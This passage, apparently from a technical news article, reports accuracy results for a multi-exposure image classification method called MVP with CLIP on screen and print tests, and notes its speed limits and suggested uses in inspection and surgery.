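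MVP has some advantage in this test because its reference values come from ImageNet, as do the pictures on the screen and the prints. Im and colleagues repeated the experiment with reference values from LAION's web images, using CLIP without the learned prompts. Accuracy then matched that of CLIP with Lens on the screen, at 82.5%, and was nearly 3 points higher on the prints, at 63.9%.

MVP is still slower than taking one photograph, and the scene must stay still. With six exposures instead of 27, it scored 86.7% on the screen and 63.8% on the prints. Im and colleagues recommend it for fixed scenes where errors have serious consequences, such as automated inspection and computer-assisted surgery.
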